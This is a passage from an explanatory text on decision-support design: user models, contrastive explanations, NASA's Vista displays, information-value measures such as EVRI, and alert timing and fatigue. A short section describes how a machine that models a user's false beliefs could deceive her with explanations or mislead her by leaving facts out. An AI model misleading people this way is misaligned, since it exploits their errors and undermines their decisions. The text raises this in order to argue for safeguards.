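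About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best on their own map. The theory assumes that a person who has all the facts will find the best plan, but people may fail to do so or may want reassurance. The researchers had drawn both maps, so they knew exactly what each participant had wrong. The studies therefore don't show how to get a good user model, though they support using one.

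### Learning from a person's choices

People's past decisions can supply this missing information. If a doctor regularly chooses the drug with the shorter course over the one with fewer interactions, she probably gives more weight to convenience. A program can estimate such weights by finding the ones that best reproduce her choices. It can then predict her next choice and, if its recommendation differs, explain why.

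Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a user model for exercise advice. Participants read about a fictional person and picked the best of seven exercises for them. The researchers collected 100 choices from 20 people working without AI. Each choice put one exercise above six others, giving 600 comparisons. From these, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to intensity, goals and preferences such as exercising indoors. They estimated a kinesiology expert's weights in the same way.

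One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The user model predicted that people would choose resistance training, but the AI recommended pilates. The program finds the important differences by scoring both exercises with the expert's weights and subtracting one set of scores from the other. The table shows this with invented scores.

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
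|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Improves flexibility | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Suits her preferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | +2 |

Participants were told that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility. The explanation left out intensity and preferences because the two exercises did not differ on them. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for pilates and did not mention resistance training.

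The analysis included 628 people. Each completed five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned help, and five more alone to show what they had learned. The simulated AI was correct about 71% of the time.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong AI advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
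| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with a predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

Participants who saw the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw an ordinary explanation. While they had the AI's help, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%). The evidence that the prediction itself mattered is weaker. The predicted answer did better than a random alternative by six percentage points, which could fairly easily have been chance (*p* = 0.09), and its results did not differ significantly from those of using the person's own answer.

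Explaining against a likely error did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. This was partly because the study used the mistake people were most likely to make as the AI's wrong recommendation and another wrong answer as the alternative, so the explanation helped participants choose between two wrong answers.

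Earlier studies had found that people follow less wrong advice if they decide for themselves first, but in this study deciding first made no difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that an explanation aimed at someone's own answer is more persuasive, and equally so when that answer is right and the AI's is wrong. They suggested using such explanations when the AI is confident, and for people who benefit from them. Participants who scored high on open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

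The user model described an average person and predicted individuals poorly. It correctly predicted which of two exercises someone would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also chose the best exercise for 60% of new characters, about twice as often as the typical participant, because averaging partly cancelled out individual mistakes. When the model's choice matched the expert's, the researchers had to use its second choice as the predicted mistake.

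Buçinca and colleagues thought models of individuals might work better, but they did not test one. For medicine, they suggested using the treatment in the standard guideline as the predicted answer, which would work even without data on a doctor's past decisions. They tested only short-term learning, by online workers who were not experts in exercise.

### Language models that simulate or remember people

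Language models can build a user model from what a person has said. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They reported that it usually predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did.

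A developer could use a simulated nurse to test whether an explanation omits something real nurses need. But predicting survey answers is different from knowing what one nurse has noticed this morning, because her knowledge of a patient can change several times in a shift, while opinions tend to change slowly.

Assistants can also keep a record of individual users. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a person's past conversations as well as details she had asked it to save. An assistant with such a memory could skip a definition it gave last week. But a record of what she wrote and read doesn't show what she understood. If she asked a basic question for a colleague, the assistant might also wrongly assume that she didn't know the answer herself.

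### Wrong and outdated user models

An error in the user model can make a machine leave out the fact a person needs. Suppose the robot wrongly models its commander as having seen the rubble. According to that model, she already thinks the detour is the best route, so the robot doesn't explain it. She sees a route with a cost of 7 when she expected 4, and orders the robot into the blocked corridor. The opposite mistake would only have made her read a sentence she didn't need. When the machine is unsure what someone knows, it is usually safer to include a short, important fact.

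Chakraborti and colleagues suggested keeping several possible models of what the user knows, each with a probability, and narrowing them down through dialogue. Asking "Have you seen the blockage in the main corridor?" may be quicker than giving a long explanation that covers every possibility.

Even an accurate model becomes outdated when a trainee learns about faulty sensors, a nurse returns from three days off, or a colleague takes over at the same computer without logging in. People also learn by watching. In Chakraborti and colleagues' map study, some participants left out facts that a teammate could work out after seeing the robot complete its route. For example, if the commander has watched the robot drive through a corridor, she knows that the corridor is clear.

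### Privacy

A detailed user model also lists a person's mistakes and gaps in knowledge. A nurse may reasonably worry that her hospital will use it to judge her performance, so she might stop asking questions. Models of groups, like NASA's trainee networks, need less information about each person but will be wrong about more people. In Europe, the right of access that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet would generally cover a profile of a named nurse. Showing her the profile on screen would also let her correct it.

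### Explanations that rely on a false belief

A machine that has a model of a user's beliefs can exploit the user's mistakes. Chakraborti and colleagues allowed only corrections that agreed with the machine's own model. They warned that without this rule, the machine could deceive the user with explanations that contradicted its own model.

The rule doesn't prevent every misleading explanation. Suppose the commander wrongly believes the main corridor is full of smoke. The detour already looks best to her, so the shortest explanation is none. The robot has told her nothing false, but if she later learns there is no smoke, she may send a rescuer into the rubble.

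A monotonic explanation would protect her because it must stay valid whichever of her other mistakes she later corrects. So the robot must mention the rubble now, even though she already agrees with the route.

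## Calculating how much each piece of information matters

A machine that chooses what to show a person needs a user model, and it must also estimate how much each fact would improve her decision and whether the improvement is worth the time she spends reading. In the early 1990s, the screens of flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston showed more than anyone could read in an emergency. The Vista project tried to make a computer select the data for them.

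### How Vista came to control its displays

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues) describes the screens that the Space Shuttle's propulsion engineers used before Vista. The main one was a cluttered, static summary of two large engines and three banks of small thrusters. An engineer who suspected a fault usually called up another screen, which showed the recent trend in each fuel tank as a large table of numbers.

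Their first prototype, VPROP, fed the Shuttle's sensor readings into a Bayesian network. When the probability that an engine was working normally fell below a threshold, the engine's panel expanded to show more detail and its button flashed red. The panels stayed in the same places, so the engineer always knew where to look. Two lists beside them ranked possible faults, one by probability and the other by urgency, which was the fault's probability multiplied by the cost of delay. A fault with a 10% probability and a delay cost of 50 would score 5 for urgency, ahead of one with a 40% probability and a delay cost of 5, which would score 2. Clicking on a fault brought up the relevant trend graphs, and the engineer could open any other data by hand.

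*Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes the next version, Vista-II, which ran on Mission Control's own workstations. It also calculated the expected utility of four actions: continuing the engine burn, stopping it, or switching to one of two backup configurations. The team surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for these burns to get the initial probabilities and the value of each action for each fault. The values depended on circumstances the engineer entered, such as whether the burn was critical. Vista-II showed a short summary of possible faults until the probability of one of them passed a threshold, then replaced the summary with the full list.

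This kind of threshold depends only on how likely a fault is. If the engineer would halt the burn anyway, reading the extra detail only delays her. Horvitz and Barry therefore looked for a way to value data by its effect on the decision.

### The expected value of revealed information

Suppose a pressure gauge reads low during a burn because either the engine or the sensor has failed. Continuing the burn is worth 0 points if the engine has failed and 100 if only the sensor has. Halting it is worth 80 points if the engine has failed and 60 if only the sensor has. These numbers are invented. The computer could add two more items to the core display: the sensor's recent trend and the tank's temperature.

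| Data the engineer considers | Probability that the engine has failed | Expected utility of continuing | Expected utility of halting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core display | 0.70 | 30 | 74 | Halt |
| Core and temperature | 0.65 | 35 | 73 | Halt |
| Core and trend | 0.12 | 88 | 62.4 | Continue |
| All data | 0.10 | 90 | 62 | Continue |

An expert who sees only the core display will halt the burn. If she also sees the trend, she will continue it. The computer has all the data, so it scores both choices using the last row, where continuing is worth 90 points and halting 62. Showing her the trend therefore gains 90 − 62 = 28 points. This is the trend's *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI). Temperature has an EVRI of 0, because she would halt with or without it.

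In general, let *E* be the data on display, *e* the item that the computer might add, and *u*(*A*, *H*) the value of action *A* if the true state is *H*. The ideal expert takes the best action given what she can see:

best(*E*) = the action *A* with the highest Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) *u*(*A*, *H*)

The computer values each action using everything it has:

value(*A*) = Σ *p*(*H* | all data) *u*(*A*, *H*)

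Both sums cover all the possible states. The EVRI of the new item is the difference between the values of the two actions she would take:

EVRI(*e*) = value(best(*E* + *e*)) − value(best(*E*))

In this example, the two actions are equally good when the probability of engine failure is one third. An item has value only if it moves the expert's estimate across that threshold. The temperature reading moved her estimate from 0.70 to 0.65, so it was worth nothing. If her estimate from the core display had been 0.36, the same shift would have changed her decision.

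A display computer calculates EVRI for a particular reading that it already has. The usual value of information is instead an average over everything a test might show, calculated before anyone sees the result. That average can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore the result.

As a result, EVRI can be negative even if the expert needs no time to read the display. Suppose the core display gives a failure probability of 0.25, so she would continue. One extra reading would raise the probability to 0.5, although all the data together give 0.1. If the computer adds only that reading to the display, she will halt. The reading is perfectly accurate, but its EVRI is 62 − 90 = −28.

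### Subtracting the time it takes to read

Reading takes time, and during a burn a damaged engine may get worse. Horvitz and Barry's second measure, the *net* expected value of revealed information, includes this delay. If *t*(*E*) is the time an expert needs to read the data *E*, and the value of an action also depends on when she takes it, then

net EVRI(*e*) = value(best(*E* + *e*), *t*(*E* + *e*)) − value(best(*E*), *t*(*E*))

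Suppose the expert takes 10 seconds to read the trend, and each second of delay loses 1 point, whichever action she takes. The trend is then worth 28 − 10 = 18 points to her, and the computer should show it. If each second loses 3 points, the trend is worth 28 − 30 = −2, and she does better to halt immediately, without the trend. Showing the trend is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 2.8 points a second.

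The rate of loss need not be constant. The Vista team asked an expert how the probability of damaging or destroying an engine rises as a burn continues after a propellant failure, and a computer could use such a curve. The measure still treats reading as the only drawback of showing an item, but an item that suddenly appears can also interrupt whatever the engineer was doing.

### Users who don't act like the ideal expert

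Both measures so far assume that the user reasons exactly as the computer's own model does. A novice may look at the trend and not realize that it points to a faulty sensor. The *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI) replaces the ideal expert's choice with a user model's prediction of what this person will do:

EVDI(*e*) = Σ *p*(*A* | *E* + *e*) value(*A*, *t*(*E* + *e*)) − Σ *p*(*A* | *E*) value(*A*, *t*(*E*))

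Here *p*(*A* | *E*) is the probability that she takes action *A* after seeing *E*, and the sums cover all the actions.

Suppose a novice has a 0.2 probability of continuing if she isn't shown the trend and a 0.5 probability if she is. Ignoring reading time, her expected result is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 62 = 67.6 without the trend and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 62 = 76 with it. She gains 8.4 points, less than a third of what the expert gains.

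| | Gain before delay | Net gain at 1 point a second | Net gain at 3 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 28 | 18 | −2 |
| Novice | 8.4 | −1.6 | −21.6 |

At 1 point a second, the computer should show the trend to the expert but not to the novice, even though the novice is more likely to make the wrong choice. But this calculation considers only whether to show her the raw trend or nothing. Another option is to show her a line such as "This reading is rising when it can only fall, so the sensor has probably failed." If she reads that in 4 seconds and then continues with a probability of 0.9, she gains 0.7 × 28 − 4 = 15.6 points. EVDI can therefore help choose how to present a fact as well as whether to present it.

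Horvitz and Barry noted that EVDI could also account for what a user has already learned from other sources, and for delays that vary with how unsure she is. Each refinement needs more from the user model, and the result can be no better than that model's predictions. In the example, the trend is worth showing to the novice only if it raises her probability of continuing by at least 0.36. Her actual increase is 0.3, close enough to that threshold that a modest error in the user model could reverse the advice.

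### Choosing among many items

With two optional items, the computer can calculate the value of every combination. In the example, showing both items gains the same 28 points as showing the trend alone but takes longer to read, so showing the trend alone is best. But the number of combinations doubles with each new item, and 20 optional items have more than a million.

A common shortcut is to value each item alone and select the best one to show. The remaining items are then revalued given what has already been selected, and the best is added, until nothing more is worth adding. For 20 items this takes at most 210 calculations. It works well when each item becomes less valuable as others are shown, as happens when several sensors give similar readings.

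The shortcut fails when items matter only together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two random bits, where the right answer depends on whether the bits differ. Neither bit helps on its own, so both have a value of zero and the computer shows neither. Something similar could happen with two gauges on one tank, if the only useful sign of a failed sensor is a difference between their readings. Valuing items in pairs would catch this, but would take 190 extra calculations for 20 items.

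Experts can also group the data in advance, so that the computer chooses among a few clusters instead of many single readings. Two gauges on one tank, for example, would belong to the same cluster. Horvitz and Barry also suggest looking for the smallest set of data that leads to the same action as all the data together. This method requires no estimate of reading time, but it can't detect when even the smallest set would take too long to read.

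The computer can also leave everything on the screen and use colour to highlight what matters. To value a reading, it calculates the effect of hiding that reading while everything else stays visible. Highlighting is safer than hiding data, because a wrong calculation leaves the engineer with a badly coloured display instead of an incomplete one. But this calculation has the opposite weakness to the first shortcut. If two trend graphs both show that a sensor has failed, hiding either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Each gets a value of zero, and the computer highlights neither.

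### Which parts NASA used

Vista-II went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It interpreted live data from the Shuttle, ranked possible faults, and ranked actions by expected utility. Its displays expanded and contracted according to fault probabilities, so the system did not need to calculate the expected value of revealed information (EVRI).

Horvitz and Barry published EVRI and EVDI two years later. By then the team had built EVRI into a prototype of the next system, Vista-III, to highlight critical readings in colour. They were still studying how to use it to add data to the screen or expand a panel. They expected NASA to certify Vista-III for use in missions within a year. EVDI was further from use because it depended on the user models that they thought were better suited to training.

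They reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista's displays and recommendations, but gave no figures on whether EVRI highlighting made decisions better or faster. The engine-burn calculation shows why the method should help if the probabilities, values and reading times are right, but not how often they are right.

### Information the person hasn't already used

EVRI assumes that users reason as the computer's model does, and EVDI requires someone to describe how users actually think. Guo and colleagues instead estimate what people already take into account from their past decisions. If people use a piece of information, their decisions should vary with it. A record of those decisions can therefore serve as a proxy for all the information they used, even if nobody can say what it was.

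The *complementary information value* of an item is the most that it could add to those decisions. Let *R*(*X*) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only *X* and knows from past cases how it relates to the outcome. Then

complementary value of *e* = *R*(decisions + *e*) − *R*(decisions)

Suppose engineers judged 100 past alarms and were right about 80 of them. They blamed the engine in 50 cases and a sensor in the other 50. The table shows how often an ideal decision-maker would be right using each of two items of information, first alone and then together with the engineers' verdicts.

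| Item | Right with the item alone | Right with the item and the verdicts | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure reading | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Sensor trend | 71 | 86 | 6 |

A designer should highlight the trend rather than the pressure reading, even though the pressure reading is more accurate by itself. The pressure reading always points to the same answer as the engineers' verdict, so it adds nothing. The trend is abnormal in 10 of the 50 cases where the engineers blamed the engine, and in 8 of those 10 the fault was in the sensor. Reversing the verdict in all 10 cases corrects 8 errors and introduces 2, which leaves 6 more correct verdicts than before.

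The same measure can compare AI models if each model's prediction is treated as a piece of information. In data on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of five models captured at least 20% of the available information value that radiologists had not used in their reports. The reports also contained information that the models lacked.

They also analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's judgments contained about 15% when made alone and only about 30% after they had seen the predictions. People judging alone had largely missed some clues, such as a flickering face, and most of the missed clues were still absent from their judgments with AI help, so knowing the model's answer apparently did not lead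 them to look harder at the video.

Complementary value is an upper limit, because people don't combine information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also notes that people may misread an AI's signal or give it the wrong weight. It adds that a model's usefulness as an assistant depends on its joint value with the person's own information, not on how well it performs alone.

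### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

Complementary value is an average over many cases. To explain a single prediction, Guo and colleagues defined an instance-level version, ILIV. It measures how much value the prediction could add to the decisions of people who have already made their own judgment, in cases that receive the same prediction. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, uses SHAP's formula to divide that value, rather than the prediction itself, among the model's inputs.

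Suppose a model adds $40,000 to a house's predicted price for its floor area and $20,000 for its materials, so SHAP ranks floor area first. But buyers can see the floor area and already allow for it when they guess the price, while few can judge the materials. If a prediction from floor area alone would not improve their guesses, and including the materials always adds 20 points of value, ILIV-SHAP gives floor area 0 and the materials 20.

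ILIV-SHAP also has SHAP's weaknesses, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and it needs examples of people's unaided decisions. The researchers collected these from a separate group, so the scores reflect what a typical person overlooks, but a particular buyer may know a lot about materials.

### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 Americans recruited online. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI model's prediction. Four features had plain names, such as the year of construction. The other two were the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, but the researchers labelled them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that participants could not interpret them.

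One model used all six features, so it had information that participants could not use themselves. The researchers added noise to its inputs so that it was no more accurate than a second model, which used only the four plain features. Both models' predictions were off by about 14% on average. Participants saw either the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values in dollars, or the same SHAP values with the features reordered and highlighted according to ILIV-SHAP.

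The table shows how far the AI's help reduced participants' average error, in percentage points.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Model with four plain features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first model, SHAP values alone did not improve accuracy, and the highlighting improved it by about one point over either alternative. These differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated each person's 12 answers as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

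With the second model, participants who saw the highlighting improved less than those who saw no explanation. Guo and colleagues did not explain this. The second model gave no information about Features X and Y, so it could highlight only features that participants had already read and used. Some participants may have counted a highlighted feature twice, like the nurse who reduces a dose for dehydration that the blood test already reflects. If so, a system should show highlighting only when the model adds new information, because otherwise the highlighting does harm.

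Although the first model had a higher complementary value than the second, it also did not help participants significantly more when results were averaged over the three kinds of explanation. It had an advantage only when the display pointed to the new information.

The experiment is a proof of concept, as Guo and colleagues say, because they created the gap in participants' knowledge by disguising two features. In a hospital or a control room, nobody knows in advance which information experts have failed to use. Experts may also have information that the model lacks, whereas no participant in this experiment did.

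The measure can apply to text as well as numbers. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to find passages that added to an existing recommendation, rewarding it according to the passages' complementary value. They showed 232 people one group of raters' verdicts on conversations with chatbots, then asked them to decide whether the conversations were toxic. Participants were right 60.9% of the time when they also saw the findings ComplLLM picked out, compared with 49.8% when they saw no extra findings.

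For another group of answers, people saw the direct prediction of a model that in theory offered the most information. Their accuracy was 48.2%, no better than without help. A plain finding may have been easier to weigh against the conversation than a prediction alone. Since people without help did no better than guessing, the result may not extend to tasks they already do well.

### When the machine's own model is wrong

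All the Vista measures assume that the computer's model is correct. EVRI treats the probabilities based on all the data as correct, then selects the data that lead the user to the action those probabilities favour. If the model is wrong, EVRI can leave out the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose the engine model leaves out a slow leak that disables the engine. The leak produces the same odd trend as a faulty sensor, but it also cools the tank. An experienced engineer would recognize the combination. Because the model lacks this fault, the computer gives temperature an EVRI of 0 and doesn't show it. The engineer sees only the trend, blames the sensor and continues the burn. If the true probability of engine failure is 0.7, continuing is worth 30 and halting 74, so showing her the trend without the temperature loses 44 points, though the computer calculates a gain of 28.

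The same thing could happen to the nurse with the vomiting patient. The dosing program treats Monday's kidney test as current, so the date of the test never changes its answer. The date therefore has an EVRI of 0, and the program would leave it out even though it is the one fact she needs.

The designer can partly fix this second failure by modeling the possibility that the user has information the machine lacks. Suppose one nurse in twenty knows something that makes an old kidney test misleading, and seeing the date would let her prevent an error that would lose 60 points. Showing the date is then worth 3 points on average, easily enough to justify a second of reading. But this only works for the kinds of facts the designer thinks of in advance, which did not include the leak.

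Two features of the Vista work could make such errors harder to notice. The smallest set of data that leads to the action the computer recommends leaves out, by design, anything that would make an expert hesitate. Vista-II also had an "auto-freeze" setting, which stopped the program from updating its probabilities and recommendations once the probability of a fault passed a limit that the engineer could adjust. Barry and colleagues included it because some faults look clear at first and then resemble something else. Freezing is sensible if the first diagnosis is right, but it prevents later readings from correcting a wrong one.

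Horvitz and Barry wanted future systems to estimate how complete and accurate their own models were, and to identify situations that a human expert would probably understand better. A machine can make such estimates for uncertainties its designers have represented, such as the quality of a sensor. But it can't assign a probability to a particular fault that is missing from its model. At most, it can reserve some probability for "something else" and show more data when the readings fit none of the faults in the model.

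This objection applies less to complementary information value, because it uses real outcomes instead of the machine's beliefs. If engineers and the model had often missed leaks in the past, and the records included tank temperatures, temperature would get a high score. But a rare fault may appear in too few records to affect the score, and a new one won't appear at all. Guo and colleagues warn that ComplLLM filters out infrequent findings that might matter to experts, and that it can miss information that the language model failed to label in the text. When two physicians reviewed its output, one noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems, which the physician considered relevant.

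Past outcomes also become a poor guide when the model or the cases change. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know exactly how good an AI's predictions are. If she knew, any new information in them could improve her own estimate. Because she doesn't, she can be sure of benefiting only under stricter conditions, which depend on whether she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

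If the user's errors and the AI's are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, she can safely give the AI some weight as long as she is sure it is at least slightly informative. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be more informative, or her estimates less accurate, before she can be sure of a gain. For example, if half the variation in her estimates is error, the covariance between her errors and the AI's must be less than half the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions in forecasting and social science and found that the two sets of errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

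### Ways to stop the display from hiding its own errors

A fixed core display keeps certain facts on the screen whatever value the formula gives them. It also lets people learn where to look, which matters in an emergency. Vista kept a stable layout for this reason. But someone has to choose the core in advance, and they may leave out something important. The Shuttle's traditional main screen left out sensor trends, the decisive evidence in the engine-burn example. A good core would include facts whose importance the model is likely to estimate poorly, such as the age of each input, any missing data, and the goal of the recommendation. These are short enough to show every time.

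Free access to all the data is easy to provide, and both Vista systems provided it. An engineer who remembered the leak could have opened the temperature panel with one click. But she needs a reason to suspect that something is missing, and a clear, well-chosen display doesn't give her one. On Air France 447, neither pilot called out the flight director's change of mode, although a panel showed the new mode when the bars returned. People who miss a fact on the screen are even less likely to look for a hidden one. Access works better if the screen lists what it has left out, such as "Temperature and voltage not shown: not expected to change the decision."

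Designers could also require every recommendation to come with the strongest evidence against it. The two physicians who reviewed ComplLLM's output liked the idea of using it to help draw up the lists of supporting and contradictory evidence that clinicians already make. This suggests that doctors would use such lists, but it doesn't show that the lists would improve their decisions.

However, the machine would normally use the same model to find the counter-evidence. In the engine-burn example, temperature lowers the computer's estimate of engine failure from 0.70 to 0.65, so the computer counts it as evidence *for* continuing. If asked for the best argument against continuing, it would show the low pressure reading again. An independent model could do better if it did not have the same omissions. Experts could also write a rule in advance, such as always showing the temperature when the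 computer attributes a problem to a faulty sensor.

Counter-evidence also has a downside when the recommendation is right. If every recommendation came with a weak objection, people could override more of the right ones or learn to ignore objections altogether.

When a user has only seconds to decide, the fixed core is the most realistic protection, and the formula can be used to choose what to highlight or add. A doctor with ten minutes can also use counter-evidence and look through the remaining data. In both cases, if the screen has room, highlighting the important information is safer than hiding the rest, because an engineer who can still see the temperature might recognize the leak.

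## Deciding when to show a recommendation and its reasons

Vista calculated the value of a reading as if the engineer were already looking at the screen, but users are often doing something else. Suppose the dosing program detects at noon that the vomiting patient's kidney test is out of date. His next dose is due at six, and the nurse is measuring out another patient's injection. The program can interrupt her now, wait until she has finished, or show nothing until she opens his record.

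### Interrupting, waiting or staying silent

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999, online 2013) gives a rule for this choice, using email as its example. A system should interrupt the user with a message when the expected loss from interrupting is smaller than the expected loss from waiting until the user would have looked at the message anyway.

Suppose a message loses 2 points of value for every minute it goes unread, the user will be busy for 20 minutes, and interrupting her does 30 points of harm. Waiting until she is free loses 40 points, so the system should interrupt. If the message loses only 1 point a minute, waiting loses 20 points, so the system should wait.

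The system doesn't know any of these figures for certain, so it averages over the possibilities:

expected loss per minute = Σ *p*(urgency) × loss per minute at that urgency

expected interruption cost = Σ *p*(activity) × cost of interrupting that activity

net value of alerting = expected loss per minute × expected minutes until she looks − expected interruption cost

For example, the message might have a 20% chance of being urgent and losing 8 points a minute, and an 80% chance of losing only 0.5, for an average of 2 points a minute. The user might be equally likely to be writing, when an interruption loses 50 points, or browsing, when it loses 10, for an average of 30. If her mouse and keyboard activity then shows that she is browsing, the expected loss from an interruption falls to 10, and even the 1-point message is worth interrupting her for.

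The rule compares alerting her now with not alerting her at all, but a system can also delay the alert until a better moment. Suppose she will pause in 3 minutes, when the loss from interrupting her will be only 5 points. The table shows the total loss from each choice.

| Loss per minute | Interrupt now | Wait for the pause | Stay silent for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 200 |
| 2 | 30 | 11 | 40 |
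| 1 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 5.3 | 2 |

The 2-point message justified an interruption when the only alternative was 20 minutes of silence. With a pause coming, it should wait.

A system can also combine messages into one alert. Suppose three messages each lose 0.8 points of value for every minute they are delayed. Showing one of them now instead of 20 minutes later saves 16 points, too little to justify an interruption with a 30-point penalty. Showing all three now saves 48 points, enough to justify one longer alert with a 36-point penalty. Horvitz and colleagues warned that this sum is too high when the messages are about the same thing.

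The researchers trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate urgency from clues such as the sender, future dates and phrases like "as soon as possible". One of them then rated 200 messages by hand, and the ratings correlated closely with the system's estimates (0.9). This was a small test by someone who helped build the system, and it doesn't show that the alerts helped anyone.

Interruption costs are harder to estimate. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that asked users to put a dollar value on interruptions and combined their answers with their calendars. If someone has a 75% chance of attending a meeting where an interruption costs $20, and an interruption otherwise costs $4, the expected cost is $16. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) cites evidence that the cost varies between people, so one person's values may not suit another. In a hospital, an interruption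 can also harm someone who was never asked about its cost. A recommendation about one patient could make a nurse lose count while measuring another patient's injection, and that patient could get the wrong dose.

### Alert fatigue

The rule treats each interruption separately, but a person who has dismissed fifty useless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Clinicians call this *alert fatigue*. A system that doesn't account for it will interrupt too often, because each alert also makes later ones less effective.

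Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and chose its alerts more selectively, which cut their number by 75% and improved acceptance. That would leave about 12 alerts per admission, so even if the hospital kept all of the roughly four that were significant, about two in three would still be unnecessary.

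*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override is not always a sign of fatigue. The alert may be a duplicate, or the doctor may know of an exception. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%). In 650 of those, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses, although some doctors may have picked a reason just to close the window.

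*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Most overrides involved patients who had been prescribed this type of drug before. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients, compared with about 4% for everyone else. Many doctors probably reasoned that the patient had already taken such a drug safely. They may have been right, but past tolerance doesn't rule out later harm, and the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were safe.

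One remedy is *tiering*, which reserves interruptions for the most serious warnings and shows milder ones less intrusively. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009). Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the tiered system did not let doctors proceed with those orders, so the 100% is weak evidence that they paid attention to the warnings.

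Another remedy is to filter out alerts that are probably false. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* proposes using evidence in the record that a patient has tolerated a drug. Some alerts need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified medicines that fired if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

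A system can also learn which alerts each doctor tends to dismiss and stop showing them. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, single hospitals have shown that both this and tiering are feasible. But if a doctor habitually dismisses a correct warning, the system will hide it from the doctor who most needs it.

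### Learning when advice will help

Programmers using GitHub's Copilot receive a code suggestion whenever they pause, and each one takes time to read. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measured the value of a suggestion by the time it saves. If rejecting a suggestion leaves the programmer with the same writing to do as before, it should appear only if the probability that she accepts it is greater than

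(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code herself − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing the code takes 40 and editing the suggestion takes 10. The threshold is (5 + 1)/(40 − 10), or 20%.

The researchers could not predict checking times well, so their system relies on the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion. It first estimates this from the existing code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If rejection is likely enough, it doesn't generate a suggestion. Otherwise it generates one and then decides whether to show it.

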